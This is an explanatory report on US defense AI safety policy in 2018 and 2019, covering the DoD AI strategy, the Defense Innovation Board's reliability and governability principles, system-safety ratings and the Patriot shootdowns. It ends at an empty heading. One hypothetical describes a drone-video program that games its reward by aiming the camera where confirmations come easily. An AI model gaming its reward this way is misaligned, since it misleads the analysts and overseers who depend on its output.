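# Reliability and governability principles in US defense AI policy, 2018 to 2019

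## What did the Pentagon publish about AI safety in 2018 and 2019, and why then?

Reliability and governability are two of the five principles for the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) that the Defense Innovation Board proposed to the US Department of Defense (DoD) in October 2019. The Board is a committee of outside experts from industry, universities and think tanks who advise DoD's leaders. The reliability principle requires DoD to state what a system is for and test it for that use. The governability principle requires engineers to build systems that can detect unintended harm and can be shut down, by a person or automatically, when they misbehave. DoD adopted a version of all five principles in 2020.

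The two most important publications for 2018 and 2019 differ in authority. On 12 February 2019, DoD released an unclassified summary of its first AI strategy, which is official policy and has "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of its five pillars. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, published on 31 October 2019, is only advice. It states that the Board does not speak for DoD and that DoD alone decides what to do with the recommendations.

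### The institutions and the dates

The Board dates from 2016 and was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In its first set of recommendations, in October 2016, the Board asked DoD for a central, well-funded organization for applied AI research, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. DoD set up a similar organization on 27 June 2018, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Its stated goal was to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its effects across DoD and coordinate DoD's AI work, according to Covington's *Department of Defense Establishes Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* (2018), a law firm's note for government contractors.

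Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, not the deputy secretary of the same surname, took over the JAIC around the start of 2019. The center was small, with a 2019 budget of $90 million according to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, which described it as overseeing hundreds of AI programs that cost more than $15 million. Shanahan (2019) described a more limited role in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He said the JAIC would coordinate projects above $15 million a year but would not control how the armed services ran or funded them. Except for the analysis of surveillance video, its early projects were far from the battlefield: predicting maintenance needs for H-60 helicopters, helping the response to wildfires and hurricanes, and spotting intruders on DoD's networks.

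Patrick Shanahan approved the classified AI strategy in the same month that he founded the JAIC, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), and DoD sent it to Congress in June 2018. In July, Defense Secretary James Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board to start work on AI principles. The Board moved to formalize the review at its public meeting on 10 October, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018). When DoD first published an outline of the strategy in February 2019, the Board had been working on the principles for about seven months.

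### Project Maven

The events of June and July 2018 followed a dispute between DoD and the staff of one of its contractors. DoD had set up Project Maven on 26 April 2017. According to the founding memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), drones were recording more video over the campaign against ISIS than DoD could turn into usable intelligence. Maven's first task was to supply software that would detect and classify objects in that video and alert the people watching it. The team was to fit the software into existing military programs in 90-day sprints.

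In May 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition urging the company to stop working on Maven, because they feared their civilian work would serve military ends. Google then said it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. The Center for Public Integrity dates the announcement to 1 June, less than four weeks before the JAIC memorandum.

The protest plausibly led DoD to ask for principles, but the evidence is limited to the timing and journalists' accounts. Government Executive's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) described the principles as intended partly to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. Klare's *Pentagon Seeks ‘Ethical Principles’ for AI Use* presented the project as a response to the worries of AI specialists, with the Google petition as an example. Klare, an arms control scholar who took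 part in one of the Board's sessions, credited the news to January reporting by Defense One, so his article adds little independent evidence about motive.

The Defense Innovation Board wrote in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, which explains the reasoning behind them, that DoD's once strong ties to universities and companies had faltered over thirty years. Much of the innovation in computing since the early 1980s had come from private firms outside the traditional defense industry. Neither DoD nor its usual contractors now controlled the advances in AI, and private firms held much of the data, intellectual property and talent. On this account, losing one Google contract hurt because DoD could not easily get the same skills elsewhere.

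### China, Russia and Congress

DoD also felt pressure to move faster. China's State Council had published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The Board reported that Russia was testing AI applications in live combat. DoD warned in the strategy summary that failing to adopt AI would leave its weapons obsolete, weaken its alliances and lower American living standards. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) noted that DoD called the Chinese threat "destabilizing" one day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI that did not name China. James Inhofe, then chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters on the morning of the release that he thought China and Russia were already ahead.

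The Center for Public Integrity read the release as a response both to critics who thought DoD careless about the risks of AI in weapons and to critics who thought it too slow. These concerns are in tension, as the Defense Innovation Board acknowledged when it warned that developing poorly understood systems under time pressure could lead to accidents, or to a "flash war" that escalates faster than anyone intends.

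In section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual law that sets defense policy, Congress required DoD to draw up a strategic plan for AI and to put one senior official in charge of coordinating it. That official must also work with others to develop ethical and legal policies for the use of AI in operations. CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, remarked that the section fitted well with the new JAIC, and Shanahan testified that his staff had used the section's language to frame the center's role. The Board described its work as supporting the same mandate. Section 238 gave the Board's project a basis in statute but cannot have prompted the request to the Board, because Mattis made the request in July and the act became law in August.

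### How the Board worked

Schmidt gave the task to the Board's Science and Technology Subcommittee. In August 2018 DoD formed an informal working group to help the subcommittee, with members from about 25 organizations inside and around DoD and from partner countries. Heather Roff, an outside specialist attached to the Board for the project, surveyed the AI principles that other organizations had published and wrote the text with the subcommittee's members.

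The Board planned three expert roundtables at universities, each paired with a public listening session. It held the first roundtable at Harvard on 22 January 2019 but had to cancel the listening session, because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register, where federal advisory committees must announce their public meetings. Carnegie Mellon University hosted the second pair of sessions in March, and Stanford hosted the third in April. So many experts signed up for the Stanford roundtable that the Board split it in two.

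The list of participants includes Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, along with retired generals, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. The Board stated that taking part did not imply endorsement. It also tested the draft out of public view, in a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise in which participants applied the principles to realistic policy scenarios and current intelligence about possible uses of AI in war. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians questioned the draft to see whether DoD could work with it, and the Board adjusted its recommendations to avoid compromising "mission effectiveness". In all, the Board reported consulting more than 100 experts and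 receiving almost 200 pages of public comments.

The Board's primary document describes a 15-month study, while its supporting document describes a 12-month process, and neither explains the difference. Fifteen months is the time from the July 2018 request to the vote. Twelve months would fit a count from the October 2018 meeting, but that is a guess. Either way, the work ran late, since the Board had been due to report in the summer of 2019.

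The Defense Innovation Board voted unanimously for the AI principles at Georgetown University in Washington on 31 October 2019. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members, five of them on the telephone, and a half-hour slot for the principles in a morning with five other votes. Most of the discussion was about whether a person must always be able to switch a system off, and according to the minutes, technical difficulties made the discussion hard to follow.

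### The five principles

In short form, the Board recommended that DoD's use of AI should be:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment over AI systems and answer for what comes of them.
- Equitable: DoD takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how DoD builds and operates its systems, and can audit the methods and data.
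- Reliable: each system has a defined domain of use, and DoD tests its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life.
- Governable: systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can disengage or deactivate them if they behave in unintended ways.

The Board called these principles goals and conceded that no organization could claim to have solved the problems they raise. It added twelve recommendations for putting them into practice, including better methods for testing AI and a way to sort DoD's uses of AI by risk. The members saw the principles as an addition to rules that already bound DoD, such as the Constitution and the law of war. They explained that the principles covered only new questions that the existing rules might miss, according to *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), the Department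 of Defense's news report on the vote.

### AI is not the same thing as autonomy

DoD already had a policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09 of 2012, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. The Board treated AI as a separate subject, defining it as a wide range of information-processing techniques for carrying out a goal-oriented task. These include expert systems, whose rules programmers write by hand, and machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data. Autonomy concerns whether a machine acts without further human direction, whatever technique it uses.

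AI and weapon autonomy can each exist without the other. The Board's examples were Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American drones with anti-radar munitions that were cancelled in the 1980s before full deployment. Both would count as autonomous weapons under the directive, and neither used AI. Maven's software, by contrast, used machine learning to label objects in video, but the founding memorandum gave it no weapon to fire. The Navy's Sea Hunter, an unmanned ship for hunting submarines, is autonomous and can use AI, but it is unarmed, so the extra senior review that the directive requires for certain weapons does not apply to it.

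The distinction between AI and autonomy determined which systems the principles covered. The Board applied them to both combat and non-combat systems, including logistics, maintenance and personnel software, which the directive did not cover. It expected that most systems combining AI with autonomy would have nothing to do with lethal force. It also expected the distinction to blur as DoD built AI into more autonomous machines, and it asked DoD to monitor how the two interact.

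### Accidents, misuse and wrong goals

The accident framing treats AI risk as unintended harm from a system that fails or acts outside what its designers and users meant. It differs from deliberate misuse, in which a person directs a working system to a harmful end. A third concern is a system that runs without fault but competently pursues a goal its makers did not want.

A hypothetical program that analyzes drone video shows the difference between an accident, misuse, and a wrong goal. It would be an accident if the program labeled a farm truck as a missile launcher because its training data included no such trucks. An officer who used the program to follow journalists would be misusing it, even if it worked perfectly. The program would have a wrong goal if engineers rewarded it for every target an analyst confirmed, and it learned to earn excellent scores by pointing the camera only where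 confirmations came easily.

The Board wrote mostly about the first kind of danger. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, a commentary on the vote, identified the Board's chief concern as a weapon that "might not perform as intended", and compared the problem to the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The Board's own wording supports that reading, since the equitable and governable principles guard against unintended bias, harm and escalation.

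The governable principle also applies to a system with the wrong goal, once it visibly behaves in ways nobody intended. The cause of the behavior still matters, because more data or testing can fix a malfunction but may not help a machine that performs well at the wrong task. The Board left misuse by American forces largely to existing law, including the law of war and the legal review of new weapons. It treated misuse by rival states as a reason for the United States to stay ahead in AI.

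The five principles mostly don't address the protest that helped put the subject on the agenda. The Google employees objected to Maven's purpose, and a version that made no labeling errors would have troubled them just as much. Only the "responsible" principle comes close to their complaint, but it assigns responsibility for how a system is used without ruling out any use.

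## What did the 2018 AI strategy mean by AI safety?

The Department of Defense (DoD) did not define AI safety in the public summary of its 2018 AI strategy. Readers have to infer the meaning from a few paragraphs on pages 8, 15 and 16 of the 17-page text, plus scattered remarks elsewhere. DoD used the idea in two senses. In the first, a safe system rarely has accidents, withstands attack and behaves as its users expect. In the second, AI makes war safer by giving commanders better information, which helps them avoid killing civilians. DoD promised research and discussion on both, but it set no standard that a system must meet before use.

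### The five pillars

On pages 7 and 8, DoD set out the five parts of its approach:

- Delivering AI for important missions, such as predicting when equipment will need repair.
- Building a common foundation of shared data, tools, standards and computing, so that units can develop and try out AI themselves.
- Training and recruiting a skilled AI workforce.
- Working with companies, universities and allies.
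- Leading in military ethics and AI safety.

The first four are mainly about getting AI into use faster and more widely, which DoD gave as the strategy's purpose on page 4. The fifth gets one paragraph on page 8 and a little over a page at the end.

DoD used the phrase "military ethics and AI safety" before the summary, promising a "strong commitment" to both when it announced the JAIC in June 2018, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Promises Ethical Artificial Intelligence Development* (2019), a column on a job site for people with security clearances. The phrase covers both misuse of a working system and failures of the system itself, and DoD did not separate the two in the summary.

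### The six lines of effort

DoD divided the fifth pillar into six lines of effort (pages 15 and 16). It first promised to write principles for AI ethics and safety after consulting outside experts, work the Defense Innovation Board was already doing. It cited Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, as an example of existing guidance, and explained that the directive requires realistic and rigorous testing, a clear interface between person and machine, and training for commanders and operators.

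The second line of effort, research on "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure AI", deals most directly with how machines behave. DoD would fund work on systems that have fewer accidents, show less unexpected behavior and bias, and resist hacking and "adversarial spoofing", meaning inputs an enemy designs to fool them. It would also study "emergent effects", which arise when two or more systems interact, as DoD expected to happen often in military settings. The "flash war" that the Board later warned about would be an extreme case.

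DoD also promised to keep funding research on "explainable AI", which lets users see the basis for a system's output. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds DoD's more speculative research, was already running such a program. The aim was to help people trust a system only as much as its reliability justifies. An analyst who can see why a program flagged a vehicle is more likely to notice if the reason was bad.

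Under the fourth line of effort, DoD would take part in open, international research on the ethics and reliability of AI, to reduce the chance of "misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". Under the fifth, it would promote global guidelines for military AI, partly through talks between armed forces. Under the sixth and last, it would use AI to reduce civilian casualties by giving commanders a better picture of the battlefield and better support for their decisions.

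### The words for failure

| Wording in the summary | Page | What DoD was describing |
|---|---|---|
| "unintentional harm" | 8 | Harm in military operations, which AI could reduce |
| "brittleness and error" | 9 | New faults that appear when people bring technology into complex work |
| "unintended engagements" | 15 | Uses of force that a weapon's commander or operator did not mean |
| "accidents" | 15 | Failures of AI systems, and incidents that openness about research could prevent |
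| "unexpected behavior" | 15 | An AI system surprising the people who use it |
| "robust" | 8, 15 | A quality that research should give AI systems, left undefined |

Nearly all of this vocabulary concerns unintended harm. The main exceptions are hacking and spoofing, where an enemy intends the failure. The summary mostly uses the word "failure" for things other than AI going wrong. On page 5, DoD warned about "failure to adopt AI", and on page 11 it hoped AI would predict the failure of machine parts. The word refers to autonomous systems going wrong only in the passage about the 2012 directive.

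"Unexpected" is also a narrower word than "unintended", which the Board later chose. Once users know that a program confuses trucks with missile launchers, its mistakes are no longer unexpected, but they are still unintended. DoD did not discuss systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. It did say on page 15 that it was committed to "both near- and long-term AI safety". Researchers often used "long-term" for risks from much more capable future systems, but DoD did not explain what it meant by the term.

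The remark about brittleness comes from a passage on the JAIC, outside the safety pillar, that explains failures differently. DoD wrote there that new technology changes the work around it and so creates new kinds of error, even while it improves the work in other respects. DoD proposed involving users early and sending what they learned straight back to researchers. On this view, laboratory testing cannot find every fault because some appear only in use.

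### What DoD promised on testing

Testing measures a system under known conditions, and evaluation judges whether it is fit for use. Verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the user's needs. DoD promised on pages 8 and 15 to "pioneer" new approaches to all four. It also said on page 9 that AI prototypes would go through standardized testing and evaluation processes.

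These are mostly promises about methods. DoD did not commit to holding back a system until it had passed a test, beyond the testing that the 2012 directive already required for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The word "pioneer" was probably realistic. In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study commissioned by the JAIC, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) concluded that existing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring the performance and safety of AI, particularly in safety-critical systems. They drew on 59 interviews within DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government and 34 in industry and universities. Staff at DoD's research organizations agreed that verification and validation were critical, but they had no solutions and could not predict which technical approach would work.

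Although DoD therefore could not have promised proven tests in 2018, it could have barred AI that nobody knew how to test from the most dangerous uses, but the public summary contains no such rule.

### Safety as a benefit and as a property

DoD described how AI could improve safety before it discussed the dangers. On page 6 it argued that more accurate assessments and more precise missions could reduce civilian deaths. On page 11 it suggested that AI could warn the crews of aircraft, ships and vehicles about hidden hazards, and reduce mistakes in office work. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization, took this as a central message of the summary, and told Axios that DoD was taking "a very strong stance saying there are virtuous uses of AI" in war.

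Whether AI reduces civilian casualties depends on its robustness, since a program that identifies targets badly will not protect civilians. To show that AI reduces these casualties, DoD would have to compare operations with and without it, whereas testers checking for robustness have to look for the conditions in which a system breaks.

A program could do well on the comparison and badly on the search for weak points. For example, it might make fewer mistakes than tired analysts over a year but mislabel almost everything after heavy snow. Its average performance would be a reason to use it, but the failures in snow could kill people. DoD gave no guidance on how to weigh average performance against such failures.

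### What is missing from the summary

The 2018 AI strategy gives no acceptable error rate, no required level of confidence and no list of uses too risky for current methods. None of its six lines of effort has a deadline, and DoD wrote each as something "we" will do, without naming an official who must do it. The JAIC comes closest to having a duty, but on page 9 its job is to "facilitate" safety, along with planning, policy, ethics and several other matters. DoD used a stronger verb, "deliver", for the JAIC's work on new capabilities.

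The summary also contains no requirement that anyone be able to stop an AI system. It describes human control on page 15 as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase covers the decision to use a weapon, but not what an operator should be able to do once a system starts to behave in unintended ways. The Board addressed that question eight months later in its governable principle.

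The JAIC did not control the services' projects, and Tarraf and colleagues found that it also had no authority to halt one that conflicted with the strategy. They were concerned that this would slow the spread of AI, but the JAIC would also have had no authority to halt a project it thought unsafe.

Some of these gaps are normal. A strategy is not a regulation, and DoD had announced that principles would follow.

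The full strategy is also classified Secret, so any claim about omissions applies only to the public text. The best outside evidence about the rest comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The auditors assessed the secret strategy and the summary as one document. They found that it listed AI-related risks but had no plan for reducing or responding to them, and that it included milestones and performance measures for only some activities. Tarraf and colleagues had reported no metrics at all, probably because they were judging the summary.

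The GAO audit makes it unlikely that the classified text of the strategy contains a full safety plan, but does not rule it out. GAO used "risk" to mean anything that could keep DoD from reaching its objectives, which is broader than the danger posed by a machine. It did not report whether the classified text contains technical thresholds or a shutdown requirement. GAO also gave the strategy its top rating for ethical values because ethics and safety were a strategic area, so that rating reflects DoD's stated intention rather than any result.

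It is also unclear whether DoD wrote the safety passages for the original strategy or for the February 2019 release. JAIC officials told GAO that DoD had issued the strategy before the center existed, but the summary describes the center as already established and devotes two pages to its work. At least some of the public text therefore seems to have been written after June 2018.

### Reactions in February 2019

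The Center for Public Integrity criticized DoD for presenting its embrace of AI "in solely positive terms" and for not defining precisely when AI is safe enough to use. The second criticism is correct. The first fits the strategy's opening pages better than page 15, where DoD acknowledged accidents, spoofing and bias. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2019) observed that the strategy "avoids specifics", and Cornillie, in *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That’s Short on Details, Funding*, described it as heavy on ethics and safety to reassure large technology companies.

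Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Axios that there was an "obvious tension" between the slow development of ethical principles and the rapid experiments DoD wanted. Bryson Bort, who runs a cybersecurity company, made much the same point in *NSI Experts Weigh In* (2019), a collection of four short comments from the National Security Institute at George Mason University. The other three contributors were largely favorable, and none of the four mentioned testing.

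The summary gives good support to Stanton and Bort's argument. DoD expected the most important uses of AI to come from troops experimenting far from central offices and laboratories, and on page 14 it praised "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". How seriously this conflicts with safety depends on the use. Quick trials are a sensible way to improve software that orders spare parts, because mistakes do little harm and someone can correct them, but they are a poor way to discover faults in a weapon.

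Tarraf and colleagues later sorted military AI partly by the consequences of failure, and recommended particular attention to testing systems used in or near combat. DoD made no comparable distinction in the summary, apart from citing the directive on weapons. When the Board published its principles, *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised the same worry about speed.

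In March 2019, current and former defense officials blamed "grave misperceptions" for much of the criticism of military AI, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon is ‘Absolutely Unapologetic’ About Pursuing AI-Powered Weapons* (2019).

### The Air Force annex

In September 2018 the deputy secretary of defense ordered the armed services to write annexes to the strategy. According to GAO, his memorandum did not specify what the annexes should contain. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Annex to The Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 12 September 2019, has five focus areas: easier access to commercial technology, better data, wider sharing of AI tools, a trained workforce, and cooperation with outside partners. The Air Force named the offices responsible for each area, which DoD had not done in its summary of the strategy.

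None of the five areas in the Air Force's plan is about safety or testing. The Air Force repeated DoD's heading on military ethics and AI safety, but its only matching objective is to "engage in dialogue" on the ethical, moral and legal implications of military AI, with the stated purpose of public trust. A few phrases come closer to safety. The Air Force wanted to field algorithms at "risk-appropriate speed and scale", keep records of where their outputs came from, and prepare for enemies who feed its systems false data. It closed by promising to "measure itself by demonstrated use of technology". A separate appendix on prioritizing and prototyping AI, which is not public, may contain more about testing.

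In *Air Force Strategy Provides Pathway for AI Rollout* (2019), Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lindsey Sheppard of CSIS welcomed the Air Force plan's use of open-source software but objected that the service had not committed firmly enough to modernizing its computers. None of the expert criticism in the article concerned safety.

The Air Force annex was typical in saying little about risk. GAO examined nine related plans from DoD and the services, including the annex, and found that none dealt fully with risk and five did not deal with it at all. A Navy official told GAO that the Navy had left risk out because it had not yet fielded enough AI to have the data for judging it, and would add risk measures as it gained experience. That approach may be acceptable for maintenance software, but it is much harder to defend for weapons, whose failures can kill people before anyone has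 collected the data.

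## How did the military guard against dangerous machine behavior before the AI principles?

DoD already had rules for testing weapons and limiting their dangers when it promised in its 2018 strategy to find new ways of testing AI. Program managers took new systems through set stages, with tests along the way. Safety engineers listed each system's hazards and rated them by severity and probability. After 2012, developers of weapons with autonomous functions also had to follow Directive 3000.09. These practices suited machines whose behavior engineers could specify in advance. They were less effective at preventing the people in charge of automated systems from misunderstanding them. Such misunderstandings contributed to three deaths in the Iraq war in 2003.

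### How a weapon reached the troops

DoD bought most large systems under its Instruction 5000.02. The Defense Innovation Board called the process well established, "even if byzantine in application". In outline:

1. Officials identify a need and decide whether to look for new equipment.
2. Analysts compare possible solutions and draft plans for development and testing.
3. Engineers build prototypes to find out whether the riskiest technology works.
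4. A contractor designs, builds and tests the product. The formal program usually starts here.
5. The contractor makes a limited number, military units try them out, and DoD decides whether to order full production.
6. The armed forces use the system, maintain it and finally dispose of it.

Senior officials had to approve the moves into steps 3, 4 and 5, known as Milestones A, B and C.

Developmental testing falls mostly in steps 3 and 4, when engineers are looking for faults they can still fix cheaply. Operational testing starts with early trials in step 4, run by the services' own test organizations, and most of it comes in step 5. It checks how the system performs with ordinary troops in conditions as close to real use as possible. A drone camera, for example, can meet its specification and still be of little use to its crew. In a developmental test, engineers might measure the smallest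 object the camera can pick out from a given height. In an operational test, a tired crew might have to find a moving vehicle through haze before it reaches a village.

The instruction also required managers to aim for some overlap between the start of production and the end of developmental testing. Overlap saves time, but DoD may pay for equipment before it knows all its faults. Frank Kendall, then DoD's acting head of acquisition, said in 2012 that putting the F-35 fighter into production years before its first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice".

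Software could always reach military users by routes other than the full process. Commercial products followed different rules, and Project Maven added its software to existing programs. By 2019 DoD was also replacing its single process with several pathways, including a software pathway that relied on automated tests and frequent small releases. The formal stages were therefore most complete for large, expensive systems, but many early uses of AI were neither large nor expensive.

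### The independent testers

People who run a weapons program have reasons to want it to pass its tests. Congress responded in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. The director reports to the secretary of defense rather than to the officials who buy weapons, and sends Congress an annual report.

For major programs, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation approves the plans for operational testing, then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes safety. By law, a major program can't move beyond low-rate production until its initial operational tests are complete and the director has reported. The law also keeps contractors' staff out of most of this testing, so that the people who built a system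 can't help it pass.

The director can't stop DoD from buying a weapon that received a critical report, although Congress will know what the testers found. The office also concentrates on major programs, so cheap software that one unit adopts for its own use would normally get no such review.

### System safety

Testers learn how a system behaves in the conditions they choose, while safety engineers start by asking what could go wrong in any conditions. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, describes the safety engineers' method. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury, illness or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

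The process has eight steps. Engineers write down their approach, list the hazards, rate the risk of each one, look for ways to reduce it, apply them and check that they work. An official with the right authority then formally accepts the remaining risk, and the program office watches for new hazards for as long as the system is in use.

The rating combines severity with probability. There are four categories of severity:

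- Catastrophic: could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in the hospital, do significant but reversible environmental damage, or cost between $1 million and $10 million.
- Marginal: could cost someone a day or more of work, do moderate environmental damage, or cause a loss between $100,000 and $1 million.
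- Negligible: anything smaller.

Engineers also choose one of six levels of probability, the last of which means that the hazard no longer exists. The percentages below follow the examples in an appendix to the standard and give the chance of a mishap during the life of one item, such as one truck.

| Probability | Chance per item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
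| Frequent | 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | below 0.0001% | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated | none | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

The figures look more scientific than they are. A committee chose them for an earlier edition, according to a speaker at a 2005 conference of the NDIA, a defense industry trade association. The limit of one in a million came from the munitions world and had seemed "unapproachable". The committee had too few levels for each to span a factor of ten, so "Remote" spans a factor of a thousand. Two deadly hazards can therefore get the same rating even if one is hundreds of times more likely than the other.

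### Rating one hazard

In a hypothetical example that uses DoD's categories, the Army buys 500 driverless supply trucks. Software steers and brakes each truck using its cameras, and it may fail to recognize a person on the road in thick dust.

1. The truck could kill someone, so the severity is Catastrophic.
2. Trials suggest that one truck in 500 will hit somebody in this way during its service life. That is 0.2%, so the probability is Occasional.
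3. Catastrophic and Occasional together give a High risk. Across the whole fleet, the Army should expect about one such collision.
4. The engineers consider remedies in a fixed order, from most to least effective. They would ideally remove the hazard by design, for instance by using only roads closed to people, but the supply routes run through camps. Next come changes that make the truck less dangerous, then added safety devices, then warnings, and finally signs, training and protective gear. They choose a laser sensor that works independently of the cameras and brakes for any obstacle.
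5. New trials suggest a chance of one in 5,000, or 0.02%. This is Remote, and the risk falls to Serious.
6. A senior official has to accept a Serious risk, and a representative of the soldiers who will use the trucks must formally agree first.

To lower the rating to Medium, the engineers would have to make the collision at least another 200 times less likely. A hazard that could kill can never be rated Low, and training never counts as eliminating it.

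DoD acknowledged in the standard that engineers can rarely work out how often software will fail, because each program is specific to its use and past records are little help. They therefore assess software by combining the severity of a possible mishap with the amount of control the software has, rather than with an estimate of probability.

| Software's degree of control | What it means | Index if someone could die |
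|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the mishap | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls hardware, but independent safeguards have time to act; or it displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person or another system must complete its commands, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
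| 4. Influential | It informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding the mishap doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | It has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At level 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 does not require analysis of the code, level 3 does not require analysis of the code or design, and level 4 requires only safety testing. Level 5 requires no safety work.

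The truck's software starts in the autonomous category. The laser brake moves it to semi-autonomous, but the index stays at 1, so the developers still have to check the code. If they skip any of this checking, the program must record a High risk, and its manager must either pay for the missing checks or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

Rating software by its control over a hazard makes sense for AI because the rating doesn't depend on how the software works inside. Some of the checks do depend on that, however, and reading the code reveals little about a program that learned its behavior from data. The rating can also go out of date without any change to the software. If operators start approving every recommendation without looking, an advisory program gains control that its rating doesn't reflect.

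DoD's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, set no ceiling on risk. It defined acceptable risk as whatever the responsible official is willing to accept without further measures, so the method makes someone answerable for a dangerous system but doesn't forbid it. The top severity category also starts at a single death and has nothing above it, so the method is poorly suited to ranking the "flash war" that the Board later worried about. DoD issued a revised edition in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for acquisition staff, now includes AI and autonomous weapons among the sources of hazards that engineers must assess.

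### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an Army air defense system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies the objects its radar detects and can recommend a launch or, in automatic mode, carry one out. Operators supervise the system and can intervene.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The British inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed, and the battery did not have all the codes it needed to check. The inquiry also judged the computer's criteria for recognizing such missiles too broad.

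The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar after his instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. The strike hurt nobody. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to published accounts, the system had falsely detected a ballistic missile, and it fired automatically after the crew brought the launchers to readiness.

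The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers separate from the Defense Innovation Board, set up a task force on the Patriot's performance and published a summary of its report in January 2005. The task force found that the Patriot had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, but it criticized the system's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the lack of a shared picture of the air battle among units. It also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but in Iraq the Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

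With those numbers, even a fairly accurate classifier could be dangerous. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been about friendly aircraft. The error rate is hypothetical, but the effect appears whenever real targets are much rarer than harmless objects.

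The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the system after the shootdowns, argued that this would be hard. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he described how automation had changed the operators' job from doing the work to supervising a machine that did it. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for long periods, and operators who rarely make engagement decisions get little practice for when the machine is wrong. Hawley thought crews needed far deeper training than routine drills gave them.

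The evidence for this account is good because British and American investigators reached compatible conclusions. But the account rests on two shootdowns, each with several causes. Working identification equipment might have prevented the loss of the Tornado without any change to the automation. Still, the cases show why a person's ability to intervene is a weak safeguard if that person has a minute to decide and relies on the machine for nearly all the information.

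Both shootdowns were mishaps under MIL-STD-882E. But the software that classified the Tornado as a missile had not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it had followed its classification rules. Those rules were wrong for airspace crowded with friendly jets.

### Directive 3000.09 in 2012

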